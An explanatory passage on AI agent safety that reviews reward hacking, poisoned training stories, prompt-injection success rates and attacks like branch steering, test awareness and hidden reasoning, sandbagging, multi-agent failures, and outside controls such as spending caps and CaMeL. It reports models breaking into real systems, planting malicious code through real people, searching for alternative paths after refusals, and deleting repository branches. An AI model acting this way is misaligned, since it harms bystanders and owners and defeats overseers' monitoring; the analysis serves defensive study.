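A model can learn to score well by means its developer never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. During the training of Mythos 5.1, some practice tasks accidentally rewarded guessing credentials. As in the password problem from the scoring example, the developer wanted an agent that could operate a computer, but the grader rewarded break-ins. The model carried related habits over to tasks outside that training. Anthropic then audited all its practice tasks for computer use and removed the faulty ones from later runs. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model, but one badly scored task can still train a model to do the opposite of a written principle.

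Reward models have the same weakness. Siddiqui and colleagues explain that a model can exploit flaws in the scores without learning the behaviour the reviewers wanted. For example, a reviewer who sees only an agent's final report may prefer a confident claim that the job is finished to an honest admission that it isn't.

Training data that has passed a safety screen could also teach a model bad habits. Suppose a saboteur writes thousands of short stories in which an assistant quietly ignores its employer's limits and everything turns out well. A screen for dangerous instructions or abusive language could pass every story, because no single one contains anything forbidden, but a model trained on the whole set might still learn to ignore limits.

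Training also covers only some of the situations an agent will meet. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, a reward model may wrongly score cases unlike the ones its reviewers saw. A developer can train a model against simulated attackers, but the model's robustness is limited by how strong those attackers were, and small changes to an attack can defeat the training. Training also mostly suppresses unwanted behaviour without removing it, so anyone who can download a model's weights may be able to restore that behaviour with further training.

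The last difficulty would remain even with flawless training, because an agent can respect every limit it knows of and still be mistaken about its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Training might make a model quicker to notice signs that a supposed simulation is real, and to stop when it does, but it cannot correct the configuration.

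Training also can't ensure that an agent is right about what it has permission to do. An email that appears to come from the owner may be forged, and the agent can't tell from its weights alone. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models but was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. It would be better for the agent to check with the owner, but it needs a way to do so that a forger can't answer, and somebody has to build that outside the model.

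### Building the rules into an agent's reasoning

Some researchers think there is a better option than either training or outside enforcement. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that before every consequential action, an agent should consult a set of rules, reason about whether the action is permissible, and then go ahead, change its plan or refer the decision to a person. The rules come in four layers, and an action has to satisfy all of them. For the invoice company, a global rule might protect customers' data, a rule specific to the workflow might require approval above a certain sum, one specific to the agent might forbid opening new accounts, and one specific to the situation might suspend payments to a supplier during a dispute.

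An agent that reasons about its rules can handle cases that a fixed check can't. If it has read the rule about disputes, it might recognise from the tone of an email that a dispute has begun, even though nobody has updated the list. Bandara and colleagues also cite psychological research suggesting that people follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them than when they fear getting caught. They report that in case studies in several settings, reasoning about the rules produced more consistent and robust compliance than external enforcement.

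The psychological argument is weaker than it looks, because Bandara and colleagues concede that language models don't internalise rules in the human sense. Under their scheme, the model receives the rules as part of its input each time, so the scheme is an elaborate form of standing instructions. If anything in a model resembles an internalised rule, it is what alignment training leaves in the weights. They also concede that the model can give different verdicts on the same question on different runs, and that a prompt injection can distort its reasoning. Case studies are weak evidence that the scheme would withstand a determined attacker.

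Better support comes from tests that Anthropic ran for other reasons. In one version of Siren, the standing instructions described the sandbox and its limits, and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked the access it needed. According to 杨, this cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, to about 2% or less for the newest ones. Because the instructions gave the agent accurate information about its limits without changing weights or blocking actions, the drop suggests that much of the straying in the original test came from uncertainty about the rules. When Anthropic also added a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and turned on auto mode, unauthorised use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Auto mode does block actions, so the models' reasoning can't account for all of that improvement.

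Anthropic's prompt injection tests also compare some models with and without reasoning before they act. In tasks where the agent operates a computer screen, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with reasoning and 3.57% without. For Sonnet 5 under the stronger coding attacker, the figures were 19.47% and 40.30%. But reasoning didn't help Opus 5 against that attacker, which succeeded 90.93% of the time with reasoning and 84.94% without. The reasoning in these tests was general and didn't follow Bandara and colleagues' layers of rules. Still, reasoning often seems to help an agent notice a trick, but it seems to do little when the trick is convincing enough to withstand scrutiny.

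### What happens when an attacker can try again

Suppose that each attempt to hijack an agent succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, an attacker has a 1% chance with one try, a 63% chance with 100 and a 99% chance with 500.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula overstates how quickly an attacker gets in. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack got through that older model's defences 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Presumably the model resists almost every attack in some scenarios and gives way early in others. An attacker was still about 13 times as likely to succeed within 100 attempts as with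 one.

Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% per try is much better. By the formula, an attacker would need about 690 tries for an even chance of success. That is a real obstacle to attacking a single small company, where somebody might well notice hundreds of strange invoices, but less of one for an attacker with many targets. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent independently had a 0.1% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one would obey would be 63%.

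Agents that run on the same model won't fail independently, so an attacker could test hundreds of emails on their own agent, where no victim would see the failures, and send out only the one that worked. Some attacks also carry over from one model to another. Red-teamers developed the attacks in Anthropic's browser tests against Claude Opus 4.7, and some still worked on later models when the extra safeguards were off.

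An agent that passes every trial in a test can still have a failure rate above zero. In the browser test of Fable 5.1 with auto mode, none of the 1,100 attack attempts succeeded. By a common statistical rule, the highest plausible failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n, which here is roughly 1 in 370. The true limit is higher because ten attempts at the same scenario are not ten independent trials, and it applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

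Training can lower p, and the Claude results suggest that it has. A deployer can also lower k by limiting how many messages a stranger may send or by suspending the agent after a suspicious request. With the invoice company's list of approved suppliers, a payment to an unlisted account fails no matter how many times the attacker tries, provided the attacker can't change the list.

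## What can testing a model before release establish?

A developer must decide whether to release a model without knowing who will deploy it or whether they will have controls such as a list of approved suppliers. It relies largely on two kinds of evaluation. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries, such as whether it can break into a computer network. A tendency evaluation (often called a "propensity" evaluation) measures what a model does when it has a choice, such as whether it uses a password it happens to find. METR's time horizons come from capability evaluations, while Siren tests a tendency.

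Capability tests and tendency tests are both better at finding problems than at ruling them out. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. It may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the company's own models, lists sandbagging among the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Tendency tests have the same limit. An agent that pays a forged invoice in a mock mailbox will do so in at least one setting, but one that pays none may not have seen a convincing enough forgery.

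### How a score becomes a decision

Leading developers have safety frameworks, documents that state in advance which test results would call for action. Some laws now require these frameworks. A framework typically sets a threshold for a dangerous capability and specifies the safeguards the company needs before releasing a model that crosses the threshold.

Crossing a threshold therefore doesn't usually stop a release. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might go on sale with filters that block such requests, and the decision to release it is then sound only if the filters work. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters. The company then raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

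Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds is meant to give early warning that AI is automating AI research. But ai.rud.is reports that the company's best tests for this have saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic, which writes its own framework, had also updated the threshold since its previous risk report.

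A company can also change what its framework commits it to. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that the third version of its framework dropped the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

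Tests sometimes stop a release. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

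Those are failures of tendency, and a small company with an invoice agent could hardly have found them itself. OpenAI's decision kept the model from every customer at once, which no deployer could have done by restricting permissions. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Outsiders can't tell from the reports how far short the model fell, or whether a rival with the same results would have released its model.

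Finding a bad tendency doesn't always lead to such a decision. In summer 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic attributed these incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that earlier system cards had described both problems.

### The failures a clean record can hide

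Suppose testers give an agent n tasks and it fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)^n

The usual upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. For small p, the expression above is close to e^(−pn), which is about 0.05 when pn = 3. The limit is therefore about 3/n, as in the browser test of Fable 5.1.

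The table applies the rule to a service whose agents take a million actions a day, which is not many for an agent as popular as Muse.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Even 3,000 clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, because a model that bad would still pass all of them about one time in twenty. By the same standard, a single failure would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 630. The true rate may be far lower than either limit, but clean tests can't show whether a model used a million times a day would fail a thousand times a day or once a week.

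Whether 1,000 failures a day would matter depends on the setting. A company might tolerate 1,000 badly worded emails a day, but not 1,000 payments to forgers.

A developer can run millions of tests if each is short and a program can score it. But the calculation treats the tests as a random sample of the work the agent will do, so more tests of the same kind won't help if real use is different. Deployers connect tools the testers never saw, and attackers look for inputs that make the agent fail. Actions also depend on each other, since an agent that misreads its instructions at the start of a long job may get the next fifty steps wrong.

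A failure rate depends heavily on which transcripts it covers, as Anthropic's search for break-ins shows. According to its assessment of the incidents, the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three break-ins, a rate of 1 in 47,000. A fourth was in transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the rate in that wider set is about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, although it counts the same three break-ins plus the fourth. All four happened in tests that one partner company had built, so either average would have been of little use to someone about to run that partner's tests.

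### When the model suspects a test

A test is also a poor sample of real use if the model can recognise the test and behaves differently when it does. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

The figure means that the model suspected it was being tested nearly every time. It doesn't show whether the model was convinced, whether it behaved any better as a result, or how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary work. The danger is that its suspicion, and therefore its behavior, might differ between the two settings. A model that suspected a test everywhere might behave the same way everywhere, and then its test results would carry over quite well.

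Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, testers will see it misbehave in 0.2% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, customers will see it misbehave in 4.5% of them, more than 20 times the rate in testing.

Nobody has published figures like these for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's audit comes closer. It found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting towards the 43%. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

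A model that expects to be assessed may behave better than it otherwise would, which is one explanation of why newer Claude models did better in AISI's tests. It may also behave worse, if it thinks nothing around it is real and sees no reason to hold back. In AISI's July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code through real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulations of the incident, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

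Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because the model's reasoning in the real case also contained the excuse that "it was only a test". So test awareness weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a fail.

Testers can check the reasoning a model writes before it acts for signs that it suspects it is being tested, but this is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's findings, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could only solve ones that would take six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic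 out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they do this without being told to. Even so, a transcript that doesn't mention a test is weaker evidence that the model didn't suspect one than it was a year ago.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models was low, up from its previous rating of "very low" (ai.rud.is). METR assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. METR gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training.

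An argument that a model is safe because it can't do something has to be made again for each more capable successor. It also gives the invoice company little reassurance, because a model far too weak to cause a catastrophe can still empty a bank account.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

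The review was itself fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and METR's conclusions didn't change during the company's review. Access has since improved, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. In October, the article reports, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, and Anthropic can't veto the risk analyses they publish.

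Better access will help outsiders check what a company has done, but it won't create good tests where none exist. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing companies' safety claims has advanced faster than the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

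### From one agent to a team

A test result also depends on the harness the testers used. In work that followed an incident with OpenAI's agents in 2026, the harness made a hundredfold difference. Deployers can combine several agents, too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and repeated the comparison with five Claude models.

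In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the budget. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Even a program that treated only 27 of the patients with sepsis, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, and discharged everyone else would cost about $1,445 a patient.

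Teams of agents mostly made worse choices for patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender had to weigh misinformation against page views. There, the Mythos Preview team did 3 points worse than the single agent, while teams using the other four models did 12 to 17 points worse. A tester who had seen only the second task would have thought Mythos Preview was the safest model to use in a team.

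Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and found that teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice the harm, and less likely to fix it once they had noticed. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but less in the news task. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with the power to change any part of it.

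The study covers only Claude models and treats the single agent's choice as the right one, though a hospital short of money might disagree. But the teams' different choice is enough to show a problem for testing. Alignment training had shaped every team member, yet the developer's tests of a single agent would not have predicted what they did together.

The agents in that study at least shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and compete for something scarce. The researchers ran 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for software changes. In each, they compared one agent serving all users with a team in which each user had their own agent.

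The team did worse than the single agent in all four settings. With the computing budget, a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30%. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

The group orders failed in a more ordinary way. The agent placing the order often committed before it had read a user's specific request, such as for only a side dish. Somebody had sent that agent the request in at least 94% of the completed orders and bookings, but it had reached the agent's working text before the agent committed in only 47% to 67% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, 45.5% came out right by chance. That rose to 73.1% when, without retraining the model, they added a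 check to the software around it that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

Instructions made a similar difference at the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to fob off urgent patients with alternatives, to act on information from other callers and to finish a booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. A developer's test of Opus 5 could have given any of these three figures, depending on its setup.

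Developers can test teams of agents as well, but this takes a lot of computation. One pass through 74 of the scenarios with a team of Opus 5 agents took about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. At that rate, 3,000 runs would take nearly 140 billion tokens, and the clean record would cover only those scenarios. There are also combinations that no single developer can test. If the invoice agent starts dealing with suppliers' agents, each built on a different company's model, the developer can't know in advance which models its own will be working with.

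### The last check before the weights spread

People who favour testing before release can accept all these limits and still argue that no other check happens early enough. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, divide oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can do all three, and can add a filter or withdraw the model if the audit missed something. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies or make anyone monitor them. Testing before release is then the only check sure to cover every copy, so even if it is imperfect, it may be worth more than a thorough check of the few copies whose owners agree to one.

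This reply is strongest for capability tests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so a good score on a test of how the model tends to behave describes only the version the developer published. Before release, the developer needs to know what the model could do after someone had worked hard to remove its restraints. If the model could then help to make a biological weapon, restricting its permissions in deployment won't solve the problem, because the deployer controls those permissions and is the person who might misuse the model.

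Public release may also be too late for a first test, because a developer may already have used a model internally for weeks by the time it reaches the invoice company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats catastrophic harm as less likely to come from customers' use of the company's models than from internal use, and it describes a separate review before internal use begins.

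## How do authority limits outside the model work, and where do they fall short?

A company that deploys an agent can seldom retrain the model or test it thousands of times, but it can decide what the agent can do. The invoice company's list of approved suppliers is one such authority limit. A larger firm needs limits that cover many agents and tools, along with a record of every decision to allow or refuse a request.

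### From a request to a payment or a refusal

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) divides enforcement into three steps. First, software intercepts the model's request and extracts who is asking, what they want to do, and what they want to do it to. A policy engine, the program that holds the company's rules, then looks for a rule that fits. It classifies the action as permitted, prohibited, or not covered by any rule, which counts as a refusal. Finally, the enforcement point either lets the payment go to the bank or returns a refusal to the model.

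The model plays no part in the decision. A forged email may lead the model to treat a payment as urgent, but the engine never receives the email or the model's reasons. If the engine crashes or takes too long, the request fails. In preliminary measurements on a single machine, the prototype answered in under 10 milliseconds, which is too short a delay to notice when paying an invoice.

Each decision goes into a log with the rule that settled it and a fingerprint of all the rules then in force, so an auditor can find out which version of the rules allowed a bad payment. A rule can also attach a duty to a permission. For example, an agent might be allowed to install software on condition that it notifies the head of security by a deadline, and a separate component raises an alarm if it doesn't. Joshi and colleagues say widely used policy languages can only allow or refuse an action.

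As with any reference monitor, all this assumes that the agent can't change the rules or reach the bank another way. The assumption matters most just after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for alternative paths when denied permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one safeguard for the company's coding agent. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the model and brings in a person.

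### Handing over as little authority as possible

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs for its current job. The invoice agent needs permission to pay suppliers when working through the day's bills, but not when answering a question about last year's bills. Permissions tied to a task can therefore be narrower than permissions tied to an agent.

Delegated credentials make this practical. If the owner gives the agent the company's bank password, the agent can do anything the owner can until someone changes the password. A delegated credential is a token that the bank issues for the agent to use instead. It can specify whom the agent acts for, which account it may pay from, how much it may spend and when the permission ends. If the permission ends after 15 minutes, a token stolen an hour later is useless. Many websites already use a standard called OAuth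 2.0 to give apps limited access to people's accounts, and Joshi and colleagues cite work that extends it to agents.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes giving agents no standing authority over high-risk actions. An agent must declare the action it intends to take, and it receives an identifier for that request. It then collects signed statements from independent sources. For a payment, the ordering system might confirm that the company placed the order, and the warehouse might confirm that the goods arrived. Each statement includes the request's identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse an old delivery confirmation. A central service checks the signatures, applies a fixed rule, and either makes the payment itself or issues a token valid only for that payment.

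Salfeld-Nebgen takes the idea from how institutions handle powerful people. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid registration and a check for dangerous interactions, but nobody audits the doctor's reasoning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) similarly distinguishes access control, which covers the data an agent can reach, from action control, which applies when it acts. Rules about actions stay valid when the company switches to another model. But Salfeld-Nebgen's system is a proof of concept without measured results, and it governs only actions that somebody has classed as high-risk. Collecting several signed statements may also take too much time and money for a routine bill.

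### What a spending cap is worth

A spending cap is much simpler. To see what it adds to training, suppose that the invoice company takes on new suppliers so often that it lets the agent pay accounts that aren't on its list. The expected loss from forged invoices is then

hostile emails × chance that one succeeds × loss per success

Suppose the company receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and a successful forger takes $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year (1,000 × 0.01 × $20,000). Better training reduces the chance of success, and a cap reduces the loss when training fails.

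| Protection | Chance per email | Loss per success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Better training | 0.1% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cap of $2,000 per payment | 1% | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Both | 0.1% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Both, but the forger splits the sum | 0.1% | $20,000 | $20,000 |

In this example, training and the cap each cut the loss tenfold, so together they cut it a hundredfold. The company can be more certain of the cap, because it can check the $2,000 limit in its own settings, while the 0.1% is an estimate that depends on the attacker.

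The last row shows how the cap can fail. A forger who has hijacked the agent can have it make ten payments of $2,000, and every one of them passes. The enforcement point therefore has to track a running total. If S is the sum paid to new accounts in the last 24 hours, it should allow a further payment x only when

x ≤ $2,000 and S + x ≤ $3,000

The forger can now take at most $3,000 in any 24 hours, but can do so again the next day. If the company checks its accounts only once a week, it could lose $21,000. The worst case depends on both the daily limit and the time between checks, and a second limit on the monthly total would help.

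The enforcement point has to add a payment to S before sending it, or two requests that arrive together could both pass even if their sum exceeds the limit. S should count all payments from the company's bank account, not just one agent's, because three agents with separate limits of $3,000 could pay out $9,000 between them. A limit low enough to stop a forger may also block a genuine $8,000 bill from a new supplier, which someone then has to approve by hand.

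### A trading limit that did not stop the trades

Stock markets had the same problem before AI agents existed. Some brokers let customers' software send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, in some cases without checking the orders first. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to set credit and capital limits in advance and block orders that would push the total over those limits. Brokers must generally have direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, so they can't rely only on a customer's promise that its software is safe.

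Knight Capital, a large American broker, was subject to this rule on 1 August 2012, when a software error led it to lose over $460 million. Its staff had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a reused setting switched on an old function that kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 customer orders.

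The SEC found in 2013 that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. Staff could watch the positions grow on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them. Staff then made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

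The Knight case supports putting limits outside the software that makes the decisions, because a working limit on total orders would have stopped them regardless of what was wrong with the trading program. But the Market Access Rule had been in force for over a year, and neither the rule nor the firm's written limit stopped the orders. A limit protects a firm only if exceeding it automatically blocks the next action.

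Companies that use agents can check this with a few tests. The invoice company could try to make a payment that takes the total to $3,001 and see whether the enforcement point refuses it. The company would learn far more from a few such tests than from a few tests of a model, because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time it receives the same request and the same total. A limit on a running total is harder to apply to harms that don't add up in dollars. If an agent sends the payroll file to a stranger, a single action does the damage, so a running total would give no warning.

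### Planning before reading

Caps limit what a hijacked agent can do. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), is meant to stop outside text from hijacking the agent. It divides the work between two models. The privileged model plans the task but never receives any outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools, so it can only return a value, such as an account number.

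If the owner tells the invoice agent to pay the bills that arrived today, CaMeL works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the owner's request and a description of the tools. It writes a plan as a short program: fetch today's emails, find the account number and the sum in each, and pay.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the emails and stores them out of the privileged model's sight.
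3. The quarantined model reads each email and returns the account number and the sum.
4. The interpreter labels both values as coming from an email. Anything calculated from them gets the same label.
5. Before each payment, a policy checks the labels. It might allow an account that matches the company's own records and ask the owner about any other.

Suppose that one email contains a hidden instruction to forward the payroll file. Only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and it can't forward anything. The plan contains no forwarding step, and the email can't add one. Rewording the instruction or trying again doesn't help the attacker. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, contrasts this with a model trained on past attacks, which might detect 99% of new ones. Willison argues that 99% isn't good enough in security, because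 attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

The email can still affect the values that go into the plan. A forger might get the quarantined model to return the wrong account number, and the planned payment would then go to the forger. Willison's two-model design, proposed in 2023, had no defence against this, so Debenedetti and colleagues added the labels and policies. CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add steps to the plan and that every step complies with the policy, but not that the values are true or that the policy is a good one. An agent that pays accounts whose numbers it finds in emails has to rely on the policy for most of its protection.

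The labelling also has to be free of gaps, which is difficult. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL could lose track of a secret. Suppose a program starts with a marker set to "rich" and changes it only if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the marker never gets the label "secret", even though it reveals that the balance is high. The program can then email the marker to anyone. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its labels prevent this kind of leak.

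### The cost in unfinished tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. Agents with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for undefended agents.

Later tests by other researchers found a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59, and few attacks on it succeeded. On the banking tasks alone, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL succeeded in 18 of 48 runs with its policy checks on, about half as many as with them off. These tests used different models and adapted CaMeL's software in different ways, so they don't establish a single figure for the loss, but they suggest that a company shouldn't count on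 losing only seven percentage points.

CaMeL lowers performance partly because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so it needs an exact description of the format. Stronger models seem to handle this better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks that required several agents. Putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

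Blind planning is especially hard for an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking, since it normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every likely turn of events in advance. The average plan contained about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading undefended ones. They were also vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many plans include a step for dismissing a cookie notice, so an attacker can trigger that step with a fake notice in an advertisement and send the agent to a malicious site without changing the plan.

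Other tasks are hard to do safely by any method. Garby and colleagues' own agent, RANDORI, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. RANDORI can declare outside data trustworthy when a task requires it. Without that ability, it blocked the attack but also couldn't make the payment when the file was genuine. Debenedetti and colleagues had encountered the same attack and treated it as outside what CaMeL is meant to stop. The invoice agent does very similar tasks every day, so even if it separated instructions from data perfectly, the company would still need a supplier list or a delivery record.

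### Permitted actions that do harm

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something its owner didn't want. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked to do, but stayed within their permissions. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository.

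Narrower permissions for each task reduce this problem, and requiring evidence can catch cases that permissions miss. In the earlier example of a genuine supplier that bills for work it never did, a list of approved accounts would allow the payment, but a rule that also requires a signed delivery record would stop it. As Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, this shifts trust to the source of the record. The signature proves that the record came from the warehouse system, but a dishonest employee or an intruder could have entered a false delivery.

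Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each acceptable. It may be fine for an agent to read the payroll file or to email a supplier, but not to email the payroll file to the supplier. CaMeL's labels can catch this case because they follow the data from one step to the next. But CaMeL checks its policies against one tool call at a time, and they can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as a requirement that every opened incident eventually be closed.

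Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole plan before any of it runs. Their software turns the plan into a map of every route the program could take and tests it against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. One such rule might be

A[¬pay U confirm]

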